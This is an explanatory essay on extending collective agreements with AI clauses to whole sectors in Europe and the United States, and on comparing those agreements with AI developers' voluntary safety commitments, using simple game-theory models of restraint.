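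Extension accounts for only part of the gap. A firm that belongs to an employers' association usually has to apply the association's agreement to all its staff, including those who aren't in the union. Firms in such associations employ about 55 percent of private-sector workers. Some German firms avoid this by joining an association on terms that exempt them from its agreements.

The OECD measures coverage by counting workers, but competition depends on output, and a firm using AI can increase output without hiring more workers. Suppose a country's 1,000 dubbing actors all work under an extended agreement, and a software company with no actors produces 40 percent of the country's dubbed programs. The agreement covers 100 percent of the workers but only 60 percent of the output. Extending it to the software company would change very little, because a labor agreement mostly sets terms of employment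 and the company employs no actors.

### Three European agreements with AI terms

Spain's current banking agreement, reproduced in CCOO Servicios' *XXV Convenio Colectivo de Banca 2024-2026* (2025), binds banking companies throughout the country. Employees have the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated data, except where the law allows, and can ask for a person to intervene if they disagree with the result. A bank that lets software make personnel decisions without human involvement must tell the workers' representatives what data the system uses, how it works and how the bank evaluates the results. Banks must also inform the representatives of technological changes that could significantly affect jobs.

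These clauses neither stop a bank from replacing its branch staff with a chatbot nor require it to bargain first. A bank might also avoid the disclosure duty by having a manager approve each of the software's decisions. *El derecho ante la inteligencia artificial*, a legal study of the clause, identifies the degree of human intervention as one of the questions in dispute. Much of the clause repeats rights workers already have under European data protection law and a 2021 Spanish law.

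The AI clause first appeared in the 2021 agreement, so its text has survived one renewal. The current agreement runs until December 31, 2026, and continues from year to year unless one side gives notice.

Italian dubbing actors have a national agreement, renewed around the end of 2023, that restricts the use of their recorded voices for AI. Italy has no legal procedure for extending such agreements to companies that haven't signed them. Its courts use sector agreements to judge whether pay is fair, which helps explain why nearly all Italian workers count as covered. But that practice concerns wages, so a dubbing company that hasn't signed could probably ignore the AI clause.

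In Germany, an agreement between film producers and two unions took effect in 2025. It requires producers to get an actor's consent for a digital replica and to pay the actor for it. The government can extend an agreement to firms it doesn't cover but rarely does, and it doesn't seem to have extended this one.

Of the three agreements, only the Spanish one clearly binds employers that did not sign, and it arguably does the least to protect work from AI. The two may be connected, because an employers' association that negotiates for a whole sector has to satisfy its more reluctant members, and a duty to share information burdens them very little.

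Agreements with any AI terms were still rare a few years ago. Esade's *Estudio de la negociación colectiva en IA y Digitalización* found that only 20 Spanish agreements from 2022 to 2024, or 0.4 percent, mentioned algorithms or AI. More have followed, although some just restate the law. At the European level, the European Banking Federation (2024) and its co-signatories declared that people should stay at the center of work and that banks should respect "human control", but the declaration contains no terms that a government could extend to other firms.

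### What extension can't reach

A country can extend an agreement only to employers that operate there. A German broadcaster can still buy an American film with a synthetic cast. A bank based in Lithuania can serve Spanish customers through an app, using staff or software outside Spain. A streaming service could order an Italian soundtrack from a company in London that makes voices with AI.

Sector-wide rules are also hard to apply to new products. YouTube, for instance, offers automatic dubbing, so a viewer can listen to a foreign video in Italian without anyone hiring a dubbing company. Extending an agreement to a whole sector should work better for hospitals and hotels, because their services have to be provided locally and still need staff.

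### Standards boards in the United States

American states have less freedom to do any of this. The National Labor Relations Act overrides state rules on conduct that it protects or prohibits, as well as rules that interfere with bargaining Congress meant to leave to the two sides' economic strength. *Model Sectoral Law User Guide & FAQs* (2026), from Harvard's Center for Labor and Just Economy, explains both limits. A state therefore can't make most private employers bargain as a sector, but it can set minimum standards that apply to everyone, such as a minimum wage.

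Some states and cities use standards boards, which typically include representatives of workers, employers and the government, to recommend or set rules for a whole industry. Sherer and McNicholas (2026), in *Sectoral bargaining FAQ*, found new boards in a dozen state or local jurisdictions over the past decade. In 2015, a New York board's work led to a $15 minimum wage for fast food workers. Sherer and McNicholas cite early evidence that Minnesota's nursing home board has been more effective than some others, because it can hire staff, has a clear process for turning its decisions into rules, and has workers help enforce them.

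No American board seems to have restricted AI so far. The boards mostly deal with pay in low-wage industries. But a nursing home board with authority over staffing could presumably require every home in the state, unionized or not, to have a minimum number of nurses on each shift, whatever software the home uses.

A board's rules last only as long as politicians support the board. After 1938, the federal government set up industry committees that raised pay in clothing and textile factories. It disbanded them in the late 1940s as part of a deal to raise the national minimum wage. California's legislature stopped funding its board in 2004 because of concerns that employers were using it to undermine newer labor laws.

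### Sectoral bargaining where states have room

States can set up sectoral bargaining for workers whom the National Labor Relations Act leaves out, including farmworkers, domestic workers and independent contractors. Massachusetts has gone furthest, with a 2024 law that lets one union bargain for all the state's rideshare drivers. The state certified the App Drivers Union in May 2026. *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement* (Block and Sachs, 2026) reports that this gave 70,000 people a union. Once the state approves an agreement, it will apply to every rideshare driver and company in Massachusetts.

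An agreement like this could limit how quickly Uber shifts rides to driverless cars. It would not bind a company like Waymo if all its cars were driverless, so a strict clause might hurt Uber and help Waymo.

Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy has also drafted a law, the *State Sectoral Bargaining Act* (2026), for states that want to go further. It would require unions and employers in a sector to reach agreement on several subjects, including jobs that AI eliminates or changes, AI surveillance, and the use of AI in hiring, discipline and firing. A state board would give both sides free access to independent technologists who could check claims about AI. If a majority of the workers who vote approve the agreement, it would bind every employer in the sector.

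One provision of the draft could weaken its AI terms. Employers would have to offer conditions "no less favorable in the aggregate" than the agreement's, so a generous term could make up for a poor one. Suppose an agreement forbids call centers from replacing staff with software. A call center could replace half its staff, pay the rest more, and argue that it still complied.

The other weakness concerns unions that already have contracts. If a union's agreements cover 30 percent of a sector's workers, the union could ask the board to extend the wages and benefits in those agreements, but not the AI terms, to everyone else in the sector without new bargaining. This is the closest thing in the draft to European extension.

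Such a law would not affect most private-sector employees until federal law changed. New York and California passed laws to prepare for the federal labor board's failure, letting their own agencies take over its work in some circumstances. Federal judges blocked most of both laws in late 2025. Washington State passed a narrower law in March 2026 that takes effect only if federal law stops applying or the board lacks or declines jurisdiction.

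### Two proposals for Congress

In the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (November 2026), Patrick Oakford suggests that Congress lift federal preemption only for multiemployer bargaining over AI and related technologies. States could then create sectoral bargaining on those subjects, while federal law would still govern ordinary contracts. Oakford argues that workers need much more bargaining leverage and that policymakers who focus on AI are neglecting labor reform.

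The narrow scope may make the idea easier to pass, but it could make bargaining harder. Unions have usually won terms on technology by trading them against something else. The West Coast dockworkers gave up work rules for money, and Hollywood's writers accepted small raises while they rescued their health fund. If a state system covered AI but not pay, a union would have less to offer in return, unless it could link the AI talks to the pay talks. State agreements would also not bind firms in other states, which matters little for nursing homes but a great deal for call centers.

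*Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders, Economic Policy Institute, November 30, 2026) puts more weight on making unions easier to form. It recommends bills like the PRO Act, which would change the rules on who counts as an employee, ease the federal ban on pressuring neutral firms, and penalize employers that break labor law.

That approach would help unions sign up outsiders one at a time but would not bind the rest. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever* points out that the PRO Act doesn't include sectoral bargaining. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* suggests that Congress clarify workers' right to bargain over AI and consider sectoral bargaining or boards that include the government.

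The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (October 2026) argues that high union membership does not always protect workers when technology changes. It did not protect the railroad firemen, but sectoral bargaining might not have either, because their agreement already covered almost the whole industry.

The same think tank has estimated that sectoral bargaining could raise the number of Americans under collective agreements from 16.5 million to 42.4 million. Even if that is right, those agreements would not necessarily restrict AI. Spain has broad coverage but had very few AI clauses in 2024.

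### Laws on replicas and synthetic performers

A statute can apply a contract's terms to everyone without any bargaining, and performers have benefited from this more than other workers. Two California laws took effect in January 2025. One makes a contract term on digital replicas unenforceable if all of the following are true:

- the replica would do work the performer would otherwise have done in person;
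- the contract has no reasonably specific description of how the employer will use it;
- neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer in agreeing to the term.

This closely resembles the actors' 2023 film contract, which also required a reasonably specific description. The law protects nonunion performers from the vaguest contracts, but it doesn't set a price, and a producer can comply by writing a better description. The other law requires producers to get permission from a dead performer's heirs before using a replica of the performer in a film, recording or other audiovisual work, with some exceptions. An heir who sues successfully can collect at least $10,000.

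Neither law restricts synthetic performers. A New York law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 requires anyone who makes an advertisement to disclose conspicuously any synthetic performer they know it contains. The law took effect in June 2026. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio advertisements, as well as advertisements for films, television programs and games if the performer appears the same way in the work itself.

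The actors' commercials contract makes an advertiser pay for using a synthetic performer alongside human actors. New York's law requires only a label, so advertisers that haven't signed the contract keep nearly all of their cost advantage over employers that have.

But the label could affect demand, since it gives viewers information that outsiders have little reason to volunteer. If viewers don't care, it will do almost nothing. Nobody seems to have measured the law's effect on hiring yet.

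The federal NO FAKES bill, which members of both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone a right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. It would apply to people who make unauthorized replicas and to websites that host them. Like the California laws, it would not cover synthetic performers.

The bill was still not law in the spring of 2026, and any version that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and need reintroducing. That spring, a White House plan asked Congress to prevent unauthorized commercial use of AI replicas, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* reported. The plan also urged Congress to overturn state AI regulations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026). Depending on its wording, such a measure could threaten state laws like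 New York's.

General laws could also require consultation. In Britain, IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes requiring employers to disclose their use of AI to staff and to consult, or even negotiate, before introducing it. This would apply the terms of a notice-and-bargain clause to every employer. Like the clause, the law would delay AI more than prevent it, but covered employers would no longer compete with firms that can introduce it sooner.

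### Conditions on film subsidies

A government that pays part of a film's budget can attach conditions to the money, such as a ban on synthetic performers. On a large film, the subsidy can be worth many times what the producer would save by using them, so almost no producer would use them if it meant losing the subsidy. This gives governments more influence over large films than any of the fines above.

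Governments have made little use of film subsidies to restrict AI. A New York bill introduced in 2023 would have denied the state's film tax credit to productions that used AI to displace people, but it did not pass. Since 2025, Germany's film funding law has linked aid to pay in line with collective agreements, a condition that concerns wages more than technology.

One reason may be that governments compete for productions. California expanded its credit to win back productions from other places, and a strict AI condition could send some of them away. American law also limits the conditions a state can attach. In 2008 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that barred some employers from using state money to oppose unions. A state that required producers to have a union contract to get a film credit would risk the same result, while a condition on AI that applied equally to union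 and nonunion producers looks safer.

Subsidy conditions also don't bind the productions most likely to do without actors. California's credit requires a feature film to have a budget of at least $1 million, twice the reported cost of *Hell Grind*. A company that makes a phone serial for $3,000 doesn't receive a subsidy either.

| Method | Who imposes it | Main gaps | Result on AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
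| Extension | Ministry or statute | Foreign producers; firms without the protected workers | Spanish banks must disclose some uses of AI |
| Standards board | State or local government | Firms in other states | Apparently none |
| State sectoral bargaining | State law and a state-approved agreement | Most private employees; driverless fleets | None yet |
| Replica and disclosure laws | Legislature | Most synthetic performers outside advertising | Limits on replica contracts in California; labels in New York |
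| Subsidy condition | Legislature or film agency | Productions that need no subsidy | Little beyond proposals |

### Objections to binding everyone

Consumers are likely to pay more when a restriction binds a whole sector. If it covers only half of a market, customers can avoid a price increase by buying from a firm it doesn't cover. Binding those firms too helps the workers because it takes that choice away. A rule that made every nursing home employ more people than it needed would raise bills for residents and taxpayers throughout the state, though many of them might think it worth the money if the extra staff improved care.

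Large established firms may welcome such a rule if it hurts new competitors more than it hurts them. The Harvard center's draft would give employers votes in proportion to how many people they employ in the sector. A start-up with 20 percent of a sector's output but only 1 percent of its workers would get 1 percent of the employers' votes on a rule about AI, while firms with more to fear from AI would control nearly all the rest. The draft forbids employers to use the talks to fix prices or divide up markets, but they could make AI expensive for the start-up without doing either.

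Sector-wide rules could also slow the gains from AI, because one set of terms has to fit firms with very different work. The OECD's *Enhancing Sectoral Collective Bargaining in Chile* (2025) associates lower productivity growth with centralized systems that leave little room for firm-level bargaining. This supports letting firms adapt a sector's terms more than it supports having no sector agreement. Spain's banking agreement, for example, has a procedure for setting aside some of its conditions. But each exception also gives competitors a way to avoid the restriction.

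Supporters reply that firms have more reason to compete on quality if none can gain an advantage by cutting staff or lowering conditions. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that strong worker rights push employers toward AI that adds to workers' skills instead of replacing workers. Its case study is a single company, Deutsche Telekom in Germany, which can show that this is possible but not that it is typical.

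TUAC's *Collective bargaining put under the OECD’s magnifying glass*, a summary from the unions' advisory committee to the OECD, reports that countries with coordinated bargaining have lower unemployment among women, young people and the low-skilled. This counts against the claim that sector agreements protect insiders and harm everyone else. But the finding comes from a 2019 report about bargaining in general, when few agreements restricted AI. The AI terms that bind whole sectors today are mostly too mild to have had much effect on prices or productivity, so there is almost no direct evidence about the effects of strong ones.

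Some American employers' lawyers object to the method itself. In *Politics, Preemption, Minimum Labor Standards*, MacDonald (2026), who practices law at Littler Mendelson, counts industry councils among the laws that unions have used to erode the federal system of bargaining, and calls for a closer look at whether such laws are valid. A standards board can indeed give workers terms they never voted for. The Harvard draft largely resolves that complaint by requiring ratification by all the workers in a sector, though employers would still be bound by terms that many of them had opposed.

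Small firms are a harder problem. Kaiser and its unions spent more than 150 hours negotiating over AI, which a clinic with ten employees can't do. A sector agreement spares the clinic the negotiation but may still require notices, committees and audits designed for a hospital chain. Exempting employers with few employees would relieve the clinic, but it would also free many of the firms that compete most directly with human labor. Fifteen people made *Hell Grind*, for example, and two brothers made *Dreams of Violets*.

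## AI developers' promises of restraint compared with labor agreements

The companies that build advanced AI have also accepted limits, mostly without a union or legislature requiring them. Under this voluntary restraint, a firm gives up something profitable, but nobody outside can make it keep its word. Some of the promises concern AI that could help someone make a biological weapon, so the harms can be much larger than lost jobs. But developers worry about competitors as dockside employers and film studios do, and two of them have written that worry into their safety policies.

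### The restraint game

Suppose ten firms develop AI. Each firm that restrains itself loses 5 but gives every firm, itself included, a benefit of 1. The benefit might be a lower chance of an accident that would discredit the whole industry. If all ten restrain themselves, each receives 10 and loses 5, for a net gain of 5. If none does, each gains nothing.

| Other firms that restrain themselves | Gain from joining them | Gain from not joining |
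|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 |

A firm is better off by 4 if it doesn't restrain itself, whatever the others do, because it saves 5 and gives up only 1. Defection means abandoning or declining to join a restraint in order to gain from the restraint of others. All ten firms have the same reason to defect, so they can easily end up with nothing when each could have had 5. A penalty above 4 would make restraint the better choice. If the enforcer catches only half the defectors, the penalty has to exceed 8.

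Firms without an enforcer might each promise to restrain themselves only if all the others do. If all ten firms make this promise, it works, because a firm that backs out releases the others and gains nothing instead of 5. But if one firm stays out, the condition fails and no firm restrains itself. The other nine would each have gained 4 by restraining themselves anyway, although the holdout would have gained 9.

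A looser condition can survive a holdout. Suppose each of ten firms promises restraint as long as at least six take part. With exactly six, each participant gains 1 and has no reason to leave, since leaving would end the arrangement. With seven, each participant gains 2, but any one of them could gain 6 by leaving. Participation therefore tends to settle at six, and the ten firms together gain 30 instead of the 50 they would gain if all took part. With 100 firms and the same costs and benefits, the stable number would still be six, and the firms would get 6 percent of the possible total.

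Economists have studied this problem mainly through environmental treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modeled treaties that no third party can enforce, using more elaborate games than this one, and reached a similar conclusion. When many countries share a resource, such treaties can achieve little more than the countries would have achieved without one. In one model, countries interact repeatedly and can punish a defector by dropping their own restraint. That punishment also hurts the countries that carry it out, so the model includes only threats they would not want to negotiate away when the time came.

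Only a few companies develop the most capable AI, so an agreement among them has better prospects than one among a hundred countries. But Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. A labor agreement with grievance arbitration enforces compliance but can't make other firms sign. Extending a sector agreement to firms that didn't sign it enforces participation. AI developers' promises have had no equivalent of either arbitration or extension.

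### What developers have promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, define thresholds for "intolerable" risk, and not develop or deploy models that exceeded those thresholds, according to Longterm Wiki. The signatories included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates, and others joined later. Each company defined its own thresholds, so two companies could both keep the commitments while accepting very different levels of risk.

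There was already some reason to doubt the Seoul promises. Four developers had agreed at a 2023 summit in Britain to let a government institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given it that access, Computer Weekly reported, citing Politico. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul promises but said regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them, Tech Monitor reported.

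OpenAI's policy is not to release a model with a dangerous level of capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a provision that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

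Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this provision. It is narrower than a general permission to match the least careful competitor, and requiring OpenAI to announce any change is useful. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met every condition. In the restraint game, a firm that will relax its restraint if even one rival defects is making a conditional promise.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause. Its original policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change with the erosion argument, citing a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards,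 "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

In a separate explanation, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results did little to persuade other companies or governments to act.
- American politics had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth, and the federal government had made little progress on AI safety.
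- Some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company. A RAND report had judged its highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible".

Semafor reported that an executive, speaking to TIME, questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a pause would leave less careful developers in front, had not yet arisen. The Philadelphia shoemakers' employers also gave way mostly to the threat of competition. Anthropic's earlier promise had worked while it was affordable. In May 2025, the company activated stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, at what it says was a reasonable cost.

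The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead but can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, it will delay development until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all the developers with highly capable models have contained the risk. One careless developer is enough to make the second promise lapse, as in the game. The first is more robust because it applies only while Anthropic is ahead, when it loses least by delaying.

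According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. The first group has a good case, because a company that drops a commitment to pause before having to give up much to keep it has shown that the commitment would probably not have held. The broader conclusion goes too far, since Anthropic did build protections under the old policy.

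Developers also restrain themselves without having promised to. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI alone decides how long this restraint lasts.

### Attempts to restrain everyone together

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the leading developers work out a coordinated way to pause. OpenAI argued that week that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a 'Pause' in AI Development*). On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly agreed (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss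 urges AI slowdown*).

If three competitors all say they want to slow down, the obstacle is probably that each would gain from a general slowdown but lose by slowing down alone. A joint agreement might also create a legal problem, because antitrust law partially exempts employers that bargain together with a union, but not competitors that agree among themselves to produce less.

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with President Donald Trump at the White House on September 29. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe promises of internal controls, an independent auditor for each company and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. None of these measures would slow a company down by itself. According to Hürriyet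 Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

The Paris Call followed on November 9. The developers that signed it promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no dates. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that it also sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak.

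The published list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies, and invited more to sign. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, was missing without explanation. The omission could be a clerical error, but an employer can't leave a labor agreement by having its name dropped from a list.

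### The differences from a labor agreement

| | Labor agreement | Developer's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it | The union, through arbitration | Mainly the developer |
| Cost of a breach | Back pay, damages, a withdrawn product or a daily fine | Bad publicity, and perhaps the loss of staff |
| Term | Usually three to six years; changes need both sides' consent | No fixed term; the developer can revise it |
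| Whether others can observe conduct | Members see much of it at work | Mostly hidden inside the company |
| Coverage | From a small part of a market to nearly all of it | Most leading American developers, few Chinese ones |

Unions can penalize employers that break labor agreements, and they have a reason to do so because their members lose when an employer defects. AI developers' promises of restraint lack this kind of penalty. A port operator that breaks the automation rules in its labor agreement owes $10,000 a day, and Politico had to withdraw two products that violated its agreement. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report violations anonymously, a third party reviews the company's compliance with its procedures about once a year, and outside experts review some of its risk reports. The experts can publish their criticisms but can't stop the company from developing or releasing a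 model.

The law is beginning to make developers' promises of restraint enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But Anthropic meets such requirements through a compliance document separate from its voluntary policy, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves the same purpose for European law. A developer may therefore be able to weaken its voluntary policy without changing the document that a government can enforce.

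Anthropic's policy has no fixed term, and the company published eight versions of it between September 2023 and May 2026, three of them after the February rewrite. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as one in April 2026 that gave a trust overseeing the company the power to approve outside reviewers. A contract fixing every detail for four years would suit such a young technology badly. But employers had to pay $5 million a year when the Pacific dockworkers gave up their work rules, while nobody could demand payment from Anthropic for giving up its commitment to pause.

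Developers' conduct is also much harder to observe than an employer's. Politico's journalists could read the AI summaries on their own homepage, but only some of a developer's staff can see a training run. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of safety tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These lapses were small, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them, but the public depended on the company to do so.

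Full access would not settle every question. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends. Labor agreements also have vague terms, such as the film contract's "significant additional value", but an arbitrator can decide what those terms mean, and the losing side has to accept the decision.

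None of the 2026 documents covers all the leading developers. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord but are not on the Paris lists, and neither document names a Chinese developer as a signatory. The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call. Developers still compare fairly well with many unions on coverage, because a handful of American companies build most of the strongest models. Whether partial coverage is enough depends on the kind of harm.

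### When one developer can do the damage

If one of ten equal publishers refuses to join a ban on synthetic narrators, narrators lose about a tenth of their work at first, and the ban protects the rest until customers start to move to that publisher. But a single reckless AI developer might cause a catastrophe even if the other nine show restraint.

Restraint by most AI developers can be very valuable even if the rest do not join them. To use invented figures, suppose there are ten developers, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if unrestrained and no chance if restrained. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 65 percent if none of them restrain themselves and 10 percent if nine do.

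They also change each firm's incentives. The first developer to restrain itself lowers the risk by only about 4 percentage points, because nine others remain dangerous, while the last lowers it by 10. Suppose restraint still costs 5, and a catastrophe would cost each firm 100. Restraint is then worth only 3.9 to a firm that acts alone, less than its cost. But once three others have restrained themselves, it is worth 5.3, and every remaining firm gains by joining. The firms no longer need a penalty to restrain themselves, but they do need enough confidence in one another to start.

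This situation is more favorable than an employer's because a developer's owners would suffer from a catastrophe along with everyone else, whereas a studio that replaces actors with software doesn't suffer from the actors' unemployment. It also makes conditional promises more useful than they were in the first game, as long as they don't require unanimity.

This result depends on how risky the firms believe AI is. If executives think each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 percent instead of 10, restraint is never worth more than 1 to them, and they will not give up 5 for it. So the ambiguous tests that Anthropic complained about may be as serious an obstacle as the lack of an enforcer. The calculation also leaves out Anthropic's main worry, that a restrained developer loses ground to careless ones and makes them more dangerous. If that effect is strong, a few developers restraining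 themselves first could do harm.

If a labor agreement protects an actor's job for four years and then fails, the actor has still earned four years of wages. Four years of caution by AI developers about catastrophic risk are also useful, but mainly if developers or governments use the time to make AI safer. A catastrophe in the fifth year could erase the benefit entirely.

### Bargaining as a way to regulate AI

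Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's executive director, told a labor summit in March 2026 that collective bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026).

His claim about speed is well supported for performers. Hollywood actors won consent rules for digital replicas more than a year before California's law on replica contracts took effect. Unions can also revise their terms every few years, and lawmakers can later copy the terms that worked. Union members know the work well enough to notice where a rule fails. Actors, for example, found and closed gaps in the 2023 contract.

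The evidence that bargaining is the most effective method is weaker. The actors' strongest clause is new, and no public ruling has tested it. At Politico, enforcing the agreement took 21 months. Bargaining is also a poor way to decide who gets protection, because the terms depend more on a union's strength than on the harm AI might do. Few American private-sector workers have a union, and a job applicant wrongly rejected by a company's software has no union at that company.

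Even a strong union bargains for its members, whose interests often match the public's but can differ. Patients gain when nurses win safe staffing ratios, and readers gain when journalists insist that an editor check what AI writes. But a rule that keeps 27 unneeded crane operators at work raises shipping costs for everyone. A union may also trade away a safeguard that the public values. Politico's readers, for example, would have no say if its journalists gave up human oversight of AI in exchange for a large raise.

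American labor law also limits which subjects a union can press. An employer must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions. A union may raise other matters, but it can't insist on them to the point of deadlock. Whether a model could help someone build a weapon would probably count as one of those other matters, even at the company that makes the model. Crabtree-Ireland's claim therefore seems right about how employers use AI on their own staff, at least where unions are strong, but much less convincing about the dangers that developers promised in Seoul and Paris to control.

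### Staff who want a say in what they build

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let its contract for the project expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The employees had no contract that held Google to this pledge. Google removed it in February 2025, and its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI.

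The change helped prompt British staff at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, to attempt formal bargaining. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. DeepMind then had about 2,000 employees in Britain. Those seeking to join objected to the loss of the pledge and to Google's business with the Israeli government.

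A union that wins recognition through Britain's legal procedure gets the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. It could not force Google to discuss who buys its models, although Google could agree to do so. A strike solely over Google's choice of customers would also be legally risky, because British law protects strikes over matters such as terms of employment and the allocation of work. The union might have more success with a clause that let staff refuse to work on military projects. Staff would then not have to act against their consciences, but Google could give the work to someone else.

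AI researchers have unusual leverage because so few people can replace them. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. But the staff were trying to restore an executive rather than restrain the company, and many of them owned equity whose value depended on its growth. Actors lose work when a studio uses synthetic performers, whereas an AI researcher with shares may get rich from the product that a restriction would delay.

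More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the American government by September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A resignation can draw attention to a danger, but it also removes someone who could have seen whether the company kept its promises.

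A developer and its staff could write the company's safety policy into a collective agreement. The policy would then have a fixed term, an arbitrator to interpret it, and a union that could complain about a breach. Until the term ended, the company would need its employees' consent to drop a commitment to pause. But the union could trade the commitment for money at renewal, and the agreement would not bind any other developer.
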